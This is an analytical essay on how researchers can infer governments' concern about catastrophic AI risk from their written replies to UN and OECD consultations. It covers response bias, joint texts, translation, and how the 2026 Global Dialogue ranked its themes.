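# Inferring governments' views on AI risk from their consultation submissions

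## What is a consultation submission, and what would count as a government's real view?

A consultation submission is a government's or organisation's written reply to an official call for views. The United Nations, the OECD (a body of mostly rich democracies that works on economic policy) and the countries that host the international AI summits have all put out such calls on AI, and they usually publish the replies under the senders' names. Researchers hope to use the replies as data on how much each government worries about a catastrophe from AI, and how that worry compares with its wish for computing power, skills and economic growth.

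Consider a delegation that answered the UN's call in the spring of 2026. The UN was preparing its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states, and took written inputs until 30 April, as IISD, a Canadian think tank, reported. The form that the OECD (2026) completed for the same call has eleven substantive questions. Ten have a limit of 300 words. The other, question 9, is a list of seven themes, from which the respondent picks at most four as priorities for urgent action:

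- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- AI capacity-building
- the wider implications of AI, which range from its social and economic effects to questions of ethics, culture, language and technology
- interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The seven themes do not include catastrophic risk. A delegation worried about catastrophe can tick the "safe, secure and trustworthy" box, or raise the concern in the 300 words allowed under question 11, which is for issues outside the themes.

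If the delegation ticks safety, capacity-building, human rights and open source, and writes nothing about engineered pandemics or loss of control, its ticks don't show whether its government fears catastrophe. They aren't ranked, and they don't show how strongly the government feels about each theme. Respondents also mean different things when they tick safety. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, ticked it and then explained that the UN should move beyond "frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. A researcher who counted their tick as worry about catastrophe would be attributing to them nearly the opposite of their view.

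### From the call to the published text

A UN call for submissions often starts with a resolution. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on military uses of AI and to report back with those views in an annex. The invitation then goes out through diplomatic channels, typically as a note verbale, a formal letter in the third person. The UN's disarmament office used one to write to states' missions to the UN about follow-up talks on the same subject (UNODA, 2026). For the Global Dialogue, the meeting's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, made the request in a letter that the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) dates to 18 March. States had about six weeks to draft, approve and send a reply.

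Governments seldom publish who drafted a submission. The mission in New York or Geneva usually forwards the request to the foreign ministry, which passes it to whichever ministry handles AI, often the one for digital affairs or telecommunications. That ministry writes a draft, others comment, the foreign ministry clears it, and the mission submits it. In a small state, one attaché may do all of this. Two offices can also share responsibility for AI, as in Switzerland, which will host the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* lists an ambassador from the federal communications office and another from the foreign ministry among the moderators of the Swiss consultation roundtable. States also get outside help, such as the briefing note that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, prepared for them during the consultation on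 military AI.

Officials then summarise the submissions. The Secretary-General's report on military AI, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), consolidates elements from the submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions". The Swiss organisers looked for recurring themes and areas of convergence. Such summaries are useful for preparing a meeting but are poor evidence of where governments differ, so a researcher has to go back to the originals. Austria, for example, replied on military AI "on a national basis", which presumably distinguishes the text from anything it says jointly with the rest of the EU.

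### Position, preference, salience and belief

People who ask what a government "really thinks" about AI risk tend to conflate four things. The *stated position* is what the government says it wants in a public text. Its *preference* is the outcome it would choose if the decision were its alone. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to it compared with other issues, which shows in what it would give up on them to get its way on this one. *Belief* is how large the government thinks the risk is. A submission contains only the stated position, so readers have to infer the other three.

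Suppose the advisers of a small island state put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five. No company on its territory trains large models. The government expects the United States and China to settle the matter between them, and it doubts that anything it writes on a UN form will influence the outcome. It can, however, affect whether a UN fund pays for a data centre and for training its regulators, so its submission is about the fund. The government believes the risk is high and may well prefer strict international controls, but it puts no diplomatic effort into them and leaves them out of its stated position, so anyone who scored the submission for concern about catastrophe would give it a zero.

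Salience and preference are easy to confuse, and the spatial models of political science keep them apart with a little algebra. Let x₁ be the strictness of international rules on dangerous AI and x₂ the size of a fund for capacity-building, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the levels that a government would choose, and s₁ and s₂ the weights it puts on the two issues. Its dissatisfaction with a deal is then

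D = s₁(x₁ − θ₁)² + s₂(x₂ − θ₂)²

Suppose a government wants the strictest rules and the largest fund (θ₁ = θ₂ = 10) but weighs the fund four times as heavily (s₁ = 1, s₂ = 4). A deal with the strictest rules and a middling fund, (10, 5), has D = 100. A deal with weak rules and a generous fund, (4, 9), has D = 36 + 4 = 40. The government takes the second deal, even though no other party wants stricter rules than it does. Its belief about the risk is one of the reasons behind θ₁ and s₁ but is not itself in the formula, and two governments with the same estimate of the risk can differ on both.

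Real statements often give evidence about only one of the four. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of how African governments present AI, quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". That ranks two worries but doesn't show how big he thinks either one is. The same study discusses the idea that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments short of money for health, schools and infrastructure put off. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete, because disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already here, and because large technology firms help decide which issues count as priorities. Their first objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, which is not already here in that sense. The luxury-good account also mixes two explanations, because a government can neglect a risk either because it is poor or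 because it thinks the risk is remote. A good scientific report might change the second kind of neglect but would do little about the first.

A government's preferences are the best candidate for its "real view", but neither its submissions nor its actions reveal them directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models two states that choose between racing to build a superintelligence and pausing. In one case, both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone while its rival races on to a risky victory. If that fear leads both to race, an observer could wrongly conclude that neither is afraid of catastrophe.

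### Whose view is it?

The discussion so far has treated a government as if it were one person. Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared foreign policy to a chess game in which the spectator sees only the moves. The spectator first assumes a single player with a plan, but after several games might suspect that a number of players, each with their own goals, share the pieces and bargain over every move. Allison called this the bureaucratic politics model, and summed up one of its propositions in the line "where you stand depends on where you sit". In his example, an American dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral testified that the plane was a bad gamble and the Secretary of the Air Force praised its reach, as their jobs would suggest. On AI, a digital ministry will probably want computing power and a security service will probably worry about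 misuse, and their bargaining may produce a paragraph that nobody wanted.

Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, argued that a national leader negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and one with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. A deal has to fall within what Putnam called the win-set, all the possible international agreements that would get the necessary majority at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. His main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of GNP. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant in public to the end, but he privately favoured the stimulus and needed foreign pressure to get it past his finance ministry and the central bank. Anyone who had coded his public statements that spring would have got his preference wrong. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*,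 used archives to challenge the model, but Putnam's advice to treat "the state" as a plural noun is sound for anyone who reads submissions.

The African material offers some slight evidence of this plurality. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements and, separately, the national AI strategies of thirteen countries, and rated by hand how prominent safety was in each set. They rated it medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its leaders' speeches. The two kinds of text have different audiences, so the gap doesn't prove a disagreement inside the government, but a researcher's conclusion about Ethiopia would depend on which kind they had read. If offices differ, a government's preference can only mean what they would settle on if the decision were theirs alone, and a new minister may change it even if nobody's beliefs about AI have changed.

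### What "catastrophic risk" and "capacity-building" mean

AI researchers use "catastrophic risk" for very large-scale harm, such as an attack with mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. Extinction is the most extreme case. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)*, an overview of the field, quotes a statement by hundreds of experts that lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have occasionally used similar language at the UN. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, a paper on international law, reports that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the experts' sentence before the General Assembly in September 2023.

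Agreed texts are milder, and UN texts are milder than most. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and a UN resolution on AI and sustainable development, in which misuse and bad design "could pose potential risks and challenges". The usual UN phrase is "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and "safety" can cover many kinds of harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety (2025)* uses it for ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as existential ones. Even the category that Iluobe and Selvan call "structural" safety, which includes AI systems with goals at odds with human welfare, also covers the concentration of power in a few companies. So counting uses of "safety" measures much more than fear of catastrophe.

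"Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. In the Dialogue's mandate, reproduced on the UN website, it means bridging "AI divides", easing access to AI applications and building capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, adds institutional capacity and links these gaps to which countries can "develop, govern and benefit from AI".

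Capacity and protection need not compete, because the capacity to govern AI is also protection. A regulator who can test a model, or a laboratory that can spot an unusual pathogen, provides both. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance (2026)* proposes a long-term support network for developing countries that covers risk governance and regulation as well as talent training. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* adds that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries, which gives those countries their own reason to want protection.

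Subjects do compete for a diplomat's time and a donor's money, but some of the apparent competition comes from how it is measured. If a researcher scores each text by the share of its words on each subject, every extra sentence about data centres lowers the score for catastrophe, whatever the government thinks.

### What the measurements are for

Forecasting is the most obvious use. Natorski argues that states keep the decisive say in AI negotiations even where companies and civil society take part, so forecasting an agreement requires knowing what each government would accept. In Putnam's terms, agreement depends on whether their win-sets overlap. A stated position is only a clue to what a government would accept. How much the government cares about a clause matters as much as what it prefers, because it will trade away a clause it cares little about.

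However, a diplomat building a coalition for a ban on AI systems that help design pathogens needs to find governments that would sign, including those like the island state above, which would support the ban but never think to propose it. Scores from submissions would miss these governments unless the researcher had other evidence of what they believe.

Some claims sweep across whole blocs, for instance that "the Global South" wants development and leaves safety to others. For Africa, Iluobe and Selvan's ratings support the part about development, but the part about safety only partly. They rated the emphasis on development high in all thirteen national strategies, and the emphasis on safety low in six and high in two, Nigeria's and Morocco's. The strategies mostly discussed near-term safety matters such as disinformation and privacy, and none gave longer-term dangers much sustained attention.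 Iluobe and Selvan also warn that governments' public framing may not match what they carry out.

Claims about "the West" need the same treatment. Dowden's speech is evidence of what one British minister was willing to say in September 2023. To infer a Western view, a researcher would want texts from many Western governments answering the same questions at about the same time, and consultations are one of the few sources of such texts.

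## Which consultations have asked governments about AI, and who answered?

Researchers can only compare the governments that reply, and so far few have. Before 2026 the UN published governments' replies to three written consultations that touched on AI. Of the 193 member states, 13 wrote individually about the Global Digital Compact, 42 about autonomous weapons and 31 about other military uses of AI. A UN expert panel also took comments on a draft report in 2024, through a form open to anyone. Japan and the OECD sent a questionnaire to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2023. The hosts of the AI summits do not seem to have collected written submissions from governments.

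### The Global Digital Compact and the advisory body

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on internet access, data and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Two years earlier, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology invited anyone to send ideas for its contents. AI was one theme among several. ICNL's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact Consultative Process* (2023), from a civil-society law centre, also covers connecting everyone to the internet, protecting data and applying human rights online. A government could write a full reply that barely mentioned AI, so such a reply would be weak evidence that it didn't care about AI.

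The total number of replies depends on the source. auDA (2024), the body that runs Australia's internet domain names, counted 178 written inputs by April 2023, one of them a duplicate. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports over 400 contributions, perhaps because that figure includes short entries in an online form. The number of governments is easier to establish because the United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists each paper by sender. Thirteen governments sent their own papers: Austria, China, Cuba, El Salvador, France, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU sent one for its 27 members, and the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, sent one jointly with China.

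The other papers came from companies, charities, UN agencies and individuals, among them Google, the LEGO Group and the Chaos Computer Club. Some submitters, such as the German Environment Agency and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, are hard to classify because they are part of the state but don't speak for the government. A script that searched the list for country names would also pick up "Youth IGF Germany" and "the Australian internet governance community", neither of which is a government.

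Only thirteen governments made submissions, but governments could also influence the Compact through a separate process among member states, led by Sweden and Rwanda. A government that expected to negotiate the text itself had less reason to respond to the consultation.

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts the Secretary-General had appointed, consulted in a similar way on its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to eTrade for all's *Interim Report* page, comments were due by 31 March 2024, the secretariat would treat them all as public, and the form was only in English for lack of time and money. It is unclear how many governments used the form. The OECD (2024) used it, but with a disclaimer that its comments did not necessarily reflect the official views of its member countries, so a researcher can't attribute them to any government.

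The form would have made emphasis hard to measure. It has six boxes, each limited to 3,000 characters, including one titled "Risks and Challenges". Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, posted a complete reply in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*. Five of the six answers come within 35 characters of the limit, so the risk box takes up about 17 per cent of the text, as it would for almost anyone with plenty to say. Bryson used much of that box to argue that few of the problems in the report are unique to AI. Bryson also deliberately repeated points across the answers, expecting the secretariat to send them to different subcommittees, and anyone counting words would mistake that repetition for emphasis.

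### The military rounds

The UN's two consultations on military uses of AI produced the best record of what governments wrote. In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems raised by lethal autonomous weapons, and on the role of humans in the use of force. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The disarmament office wrote to every state on 1 February 2024. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reproduces, country by country, the replies that 42 member states and the State of Palestine had sent by 25 May. It also includes two joint texts, with 22 and 14 signatories, and a reply from the EU.

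Other published counts are higher. In *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, Klare and Liang (2024) say that the report covers 73 states, counting UN members that wrote individually, signed a joint text or belong to the EU. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counts 49 individual states in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) because it includes late replies. All three counts are correct, but they give response rates of 22, 25 and 38 per cent, so an analyst has to choose between them. All three are well below the 152 states that, as the campaign notes, had voted for the resolution.

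The following year's round covered military AI other than autonomous weapons. The disarmament office sent its letter on 12 February 2025 and closed the annex on 11 April, giving governments two months to reply, compared with almost four the year before. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) contains replies from 31 member states and the EU. The shorter deadline may explain part of the drop in replies, though the subject was also broader and newer to most foreign ministries.

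The 2025 replies are the more useful of the two for studying catastrophic risk. According to the Secretary-General's summary, several states feared that AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors, with biological weapons a particular concern. The summary also lists loss of human control, "especially in the context of the use of force". But the question was about military AI, so a government worried about a civilian laboratory's model escaping control had no obvious place to raise that concern.

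Since then diplomats have mostly discussed these subjects in person. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists speakers at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, including Belgium, Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria, none of which had an individual text in the 2024 annex. Speeches can fill some of the gaps in the written record, though speaking after hearing other delegations is different from drafting a written submission. The UN held follow-up talks on military AI in general in 2026.

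### The OECD's questionnaire and the Hiroshima Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima Process, a G7 programme on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In June, Japan sent the other members a questionnaire and asked the OECD to analyse the answers, according to 上河辺 (2023), *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, an article for the Japanese digital policy institute JIPDEC. Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named violations of intellectual property and threats to privacy. In testimony to parliament, published on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner gave the same order, with bias and discrimination fourth. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* also puts false information first.

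The ministers' statement, G7 (2023), adds transparency, fairness, and "security and safety" to the concerns. The opportunities it lists include productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare, and help with the climate crisis. Both the statement and 上河辺's article report only totals, not which government gave which answer, so we can use the questionnaire to describe the G7 as a group but not to compare, for example, Italy with Canada.

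The ministers' list doesn't include catastrophe, unless "security and safety" covers it. Yet in November 2023, five months after the questionnaire, all seven governments signed the declaration of the British AI summit, which warned of catastrophic harm. Their beliefs may have changed in between, but differences between the questionnaire and the summit could also explain this. The questionnaire was about generative AI, while the summit was about the most capable models, and Britain had chosen safety as its theme. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls the questionnaire results a "snapshot in time".

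The Hiroshima Process reporting framework is a questionnaire for organisations that build or use advanced AI, rather than for governments, and asks how they follow the G7's code of conduct. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes a trial with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) lists seven Japanese participants, all of them companies, such as Fujitsu and SoftBank. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also reported, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a transatlantic business chamber's copy of an OECD release. The replies are good evidence of corporate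 practice but no evidence of what the Japanese government wants.

### The AI summits

None of the hosts of the four AI summits, at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), seems to have published a set of national submissions. Where the hosts consulted in writing, they mostly heard from respondents other than governments. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. The organisers in Paris consulted citizens and expert organisations, and India's IT ministry invited ideas from the public. For the Geneva summit in 2027, the Swiss have so far held a roundtable and summarised its themes.

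Governments told the hosts what they wanted while negotiating the declarations, but the drafts are private. Only the final texts and the lists of signatories are public. A signature shows that a government could accept a text that others had largely written, which is useful to know but is a different kind of evidence from a reply in its own words.

### Who stays silent

The governments that wrote individually were not a representative sample of UN members. This table groups them by the UN's statistical regions, which put Russia in Europe and Türkiye in Asia.

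| Region (UN members) | Global Digital Compact, 2022–23 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Americas (35) | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Asia (47) | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Europe (43) | 6 | 18 | 15 |
| Oceania (14) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All (193) | 13 | 42 | 31 |
| All, with signatories of joint texts | over 160 | 73 | 49 |

In 2024 a European government was more than seven times as likely to reply as an African one. The three African replies that year came from Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone, and in 2025 only Egypt replied from Africa. Countries that the World Bank then classed as high-income were also overrepresented in 2025, making up 19 of the 31 governments that replied but only about a third of UN members. No low-income country replied that year, and only Malawi and Sierra Leone did in 2024.

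Some AI powers are missing as well. The United States replied in 2023 and 2024 but is absent from the 2025 annex on military AI. Russia, India and Brazil sent no government text on the Compact, although India and Brazil belong to the G77, which submitted a joint text. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have spent heavily on AI computing, wrote nothing of their own in any of the three rounds. Only eight governments wrote individually every time and can be followed across all three rounds: Austria, China, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Natorski observes that few states take part actively and continuously in the main international work on AI governance, and these eight seem to make up much of that group.

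Governments may fail to respond for reasons other than indifference. A small mission may have only one disarmament diplomat, who also covers nuclear weapons and landmines. A ministry may miss the deadline. Brazil and Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, have no individual text in the 2024 annex, but both appear in the campaign's overview three months later. Other governments may think that their regional group has already made the point. A powerful government may prefer to say nothing because others can hold it to a published position.

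### What silence does to an average

Suppose a region has ten countries, and each government's actual concern about catastrophic risk could be scored from 0 to 10. Four countries have a well-staffed AI office, and they score 8, 7, 7 and 6. The other six have no such office and score 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The true average is 4.6.

Now the UN sends out its call. Three of the well-staffed governments reply, those with scores of 8, 7 and 6, and one of the others does, with a score of 3. Even if every reply is perfectly sincere, the average of the four is 6.0, which is 1.4 points too high. The general rule is

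bias = Cov(r, y) / r̄

where y is a government's score, r is 1 if it replies and 0 if it doesn't, r̄ is the share that reply, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two move together. Here the covariance is 0.56 and r̄ is 0.4, which gives 1.4. If replying had nothing to do with the score, the covariance would be zero on average and even a small sample would be about right.

The same rule can be written using the correlation between replying and caring. The bias is then that correlation times the standard deviation of the scores times √((1 − r̄)/r̄). The last term is about 2.3 for the 31 replies of 2025, so with a standard deviation of 2 points, a correlation of 0.2 moves the average by 0.9 points. For the 13 replies about the Compact, the same correlation and standard deviation would move it by 1.5 points. A correlation of that size is plausible, since a government that worries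 about AI is more likely to have officials who can write about it.

The standard remedy is to weight the replies. In the invented region, the well-staffed countries that replied average 7 and represent four countries, and the one other reply, a 3, represents six. The weighted average is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.6, which matches the region's true average. That worked only because the understaffed government that replied was typical of its group. If the one with a score of 5 had replied instead, perhaps because it was the most worried of the six, the weighted average would be 5.8. Weighting by region or income corrects for higher reply rates among rich countries, but not among worried ones. For Africa in 2025, weighting by region would make Egypt's reply represent all 54 states.

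### Joint replies

A joint text makes the sample look bigger without adding much information. In the ten-country example, suppose the six countries without an AI office sign a common text that scores 2, while the same three others write individually. The average is 5.75 if the researcher counts each text once and 3.67 if each signatory counts separately. The true average is still 4.6, so the first method gives too high a figure and the second too low.

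Counting signatories raises the number of governments behind a text on the Compact from 13 to over 160, mostly because of a single G77 paper. In the 2025 military round, the EU's reply is the only text for 18 of its members. Giving each of them the EU's score would produce a dataset of 49 governments, more than a third of them with identical scores. A statistical test that treated those 18 scores as independent observations would greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

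Some governments also appear in several submissions. Costa Rica and Guatemala each signed both joint texts on autonomous weapons and sent one of their own. Spain sent its own reply, signed a text with Latin American states and is covered by the EU's. Its own reply is the obvious choice for Spain's position. Portugal is party to the same two joint texts as Spain but sent no reply of its own, so its position has to be inferred from a compromise with either Brazil or Germany.

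A joint text is evidence of what each signatory found acceptable, but it is weak evidence of how much any one of them cared, since bargaining tends to remove whatever a single member felt strongly about. It is probably best to analyse individual replies and joint texts separately and to report how many states are covered only by a joint text. Some joint texts were also written before the consultation they answer. CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, answered the 2024 call with a declaration it had adopted in September 2023, before the General Assembly had asked for views.

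### Translation

Most text-analysis tools need every document in one language, but governments reply in several. The replies in the 2024 annex were written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and the 2025 annex has French instead of Arabic. The UN translates replies that arrive on time into English, but the disarmament office posts late ones on its website only in the original language. A data set of English texts is therefore more likely to miss a late reply from a Spanish-speaking government than one from an English-speaking government.

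Translation also changes the words that a program counts. In Stop Killer Robots' English summaries, Argentina wants "significant human control" over autonomous weapons and Costa Rica wants "Meaningful Human Control". Both governments wrote in Spanish, and the usual Spanish phrase, *control humano significativo*, can be translated either way. A search for "meaningful human control", the standard English term in this debate, would find Costa Rica and miss Argentina, though the two may have written the same thing. Stop Killer Robots warns that its summaries may contain small errors from translation. Researchers can reduce the problem by working from the originals, or by translating them all with the same system so that the errors are at least consistent.

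### Summaries by a secretariat

The summary in each UN report is ten to fifteen pages long, and the "without prejudice" clause means that its wording binds no government. In practice, it leaves out who said what, using undefined phrases such as "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed". The United Nations report on autonomous weapons notes a view that a focus on meaningful human control was "not useful", without attributing it to anyone. The submissions show that Australia, for one, argued against a standard of human control.

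The vague numbers can sometimes be checked. Where the UN wrote that "many States" stressed human control over the use of force, Stop Killer Robots counted 36 of 58 submissions in favour of a standard of human control, from a slightly larger set of replies. It is harder to tell how many states the word "several" covers in the 2025 summary, where the "several" that feared the spread of weapons of mass destruction could be four of the 31 or fifteen.

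The people who write summaries have views too. The 2024 report appeared in the name of Secretary-General António Guterres, who had publicly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. His conclusions are in a separate section, and there is no sign that his staff distorted the rest, but they did decide what counted as a theme. Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty, and its summaries often begin with whether the government supports one. Its entry on Canada opens with the point that Canada "has not yet declared support" and gives Canada's reason later, which is that it finds it unclear which gaps in the existing international framework a treaty would fill.

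The individual texts are usually not hard to find. Israel's reply on autonomous weapons, for example, is on the disarmament office's website. It mentions both advantages and challenges, then argues that such weapons may serve humanitarian as well as military purposes. In the summary, that argument could only appear as the view of an unnamed state.

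## What did governments put first in the UN's 2026 consultation?

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives these results. The UN announced them on 6 July 2026, the day the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva.

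The consultation was far larger than the earlier ones. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue reports 1,532 unique submissions and says the form closed on 30 April. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. Governments can only have sent a small part. They would make up 13 per cent of the total if all 193 member states had replied once each, and less than 4 per cent if they had replied at the same rate as they did about autonomous weapons in 2024.

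The press release doesn't include the number of government replies, percentages for any theme or an explanation of how the organisers worked out the ranking. The only result with a figure is that more than five hundred submissions asked for the Dialogue to continue after July. ITU presents this as an area of consensus, though it is about a third of the total. The UN has put the submissions on its website, so researchers can redo the count.

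In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for a policy meeting, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) initially repeat that "most other groups" ranked safety first. Their discussion questions make the claim slightly stronger, changing it to "nearly every other stakeholder group". They also ask how to prioritise capacity and safety, which treats the two as rivals, but the form let respondents choose both.

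### What the form asked

Question 9 asked which themes were the respondent's priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", which is different from asking which problem is the most serious. A telecommunications ministry that already runs training courses can soon engage in capacity-building. If no company in its country trains large models, it can do much less about engineered viruses, even if the minister is very worried about them. The OECD seems to have understood the question as asking where it could help, since it explained its choices as reflecting its "potential contribution".

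The seven themes come from the General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue, and a UN page matches each theme to a sub-paragraph of that resolution. States adopted it by consensus in August 2025, so adding a theme on catastrophic risk would have needed everyone's agreement. The absence of such a theme is therefore evidence of what 193 governments could agree to list, but only weak evidence of what any of them feared. The UN raised catastrophic harm more openly in its publicity. A UN News preview, republished as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), described the meeting's central question as whether AI can benefit everyone without such harm.

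The rest of the form also left little space for discussing catastrophe. Six of the ten text boxes were about the Dialogue or who should take part in it, including what would make it a success, which initiatives it should build on and how to run the sessions. A respondent who filled every box would write 3,000 words, with at most 1,200 on AI policy. One of the other four boxes, question 12, asked how governance gaps "are" affecting the respondent's country, region or sector. A government could easily describe a shortage of computing power in its answer, but not the effects of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

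Question 11 asked about issues outside the themes, so it was the obvious place to raise a concern they missed. The OECD used it to suggest discussions of AI agents, open models, health, finance and education. CFG, a Brussels think tank, used it to write about how hard it is to take back decisions handed to machines, and about the few companies that control the supply of advanced chips. A government that left out catastrophe there passed up a real opportunity to raise it, though a busy official may have skipped a question that looked optional.

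The groups that put safety first may not have been thinking of catastrophe either. CFG treated "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as covering its other three choices. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, explained the theme in terms of reliability and users' trust, which help to sell AI. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of civil-society organisations, asked the Dialogue to look beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety". (Its text is dated 7 May, a week after the deadline, so it may not be among the 1,532.) We can't tell how common such views were from three respondents out of more than a thousand.

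The organisers also changed the categories while people were replying. In April the co-chairs circulated a draft that merged the seven themes into four clusters for the meeting:

- opportunities and implications
- AI divides, which covers capacity-building and open source
- safety, together with the interoperability of different countries' rules
- human rights, together with transparency, accountability and oversight

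The OECD chose themes from the first list and explained its choices using the second. Researchers comparing the written replies with the Geneva discussions have to convert one list's categories into the other's, and "safety" has a broader meaning in the second list.

### From ticks to a ranking

The form let respondents tick up to four themes but not rank them, so "ranked first" almost certainly means "ticked most often". Here are invented results for ten governments and a hundred civil-society groups, each of which ticked four themes.

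| Theme | 10 governments | 100 civil-society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | 9 | 64 |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 8 | 70 |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | 7 | 66 |
| Social, economic and other implications | 6 | 60 |
| Human rights | 4 | 62 |
| Open source, open data and open models | 3 | 43 |
| Interoperability | 3 | 35 |

These numbers would produce the UN's headline finding that governments put capacity-building first and civil society put safety first. But 80 per cent of the governments ticked safety, compared with 70 per cent of the civil-society groups. Capacity-building came first among governments because even more of them ticked it.

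The order among the governments also depends on very few of them. If nine of ten ticked capacity-building and eight ticked safety, at least seven ticked both (9 + 8 − 10 = 7). Those seven don't affect the difference, so at most three governments determine which theme comes first. If one that ticked only capacity-building had ticked only safety instead, safety would lead by nine to eight.

A different question could have reversed the result even if every government held the same views. If the form had asked for a single top priority, six of the ten governments might have named safety, three capacity-building and one human rights. Counting ticks favours themes that most respondents accept as one of four, even if few would rank them first. This is a reasonable way to set an agenda, which is what the organisers needed, but it doesn't measure salience in the sense of what a government would give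 up for a theme.

The ranking also depends on how the themes are divided. A government worried about losing control of AI systems might tick "human oversight" but not "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". In the invented data, all ten governments could have ticked at least one of those two themes, one more than ticked capacity-building. Grouping capacity-building with open source could shift the result back toward capacity-building. The resolution's drafters divided the themes for diplomatic reasons.

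A respondent who picked four of the seven themes at random would include safety about 57 per cent of the time. If about that share of governments chose safety, there would be almost no evidence that they were especially concerned about it. If only 30 per cent did, that would be evidence of indifference, at least to the UN's version of safety. The headline is consistent with either figure, and with 80 per cent.

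### What governments said in Geneva

By the UN's count, delegations from 163 countries attended. Their statements are less constrained than the form because nobody had to choose from a list. But the programme in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists a plenary for heads of delegation titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", so a minister who stuck to that subject would talk about benefits.

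The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, whose remarks stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as outside the Dialogue or peripheral to it. That description fairly reflects the rank of its representative, but it would be wrong to code the United States as silent. For the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

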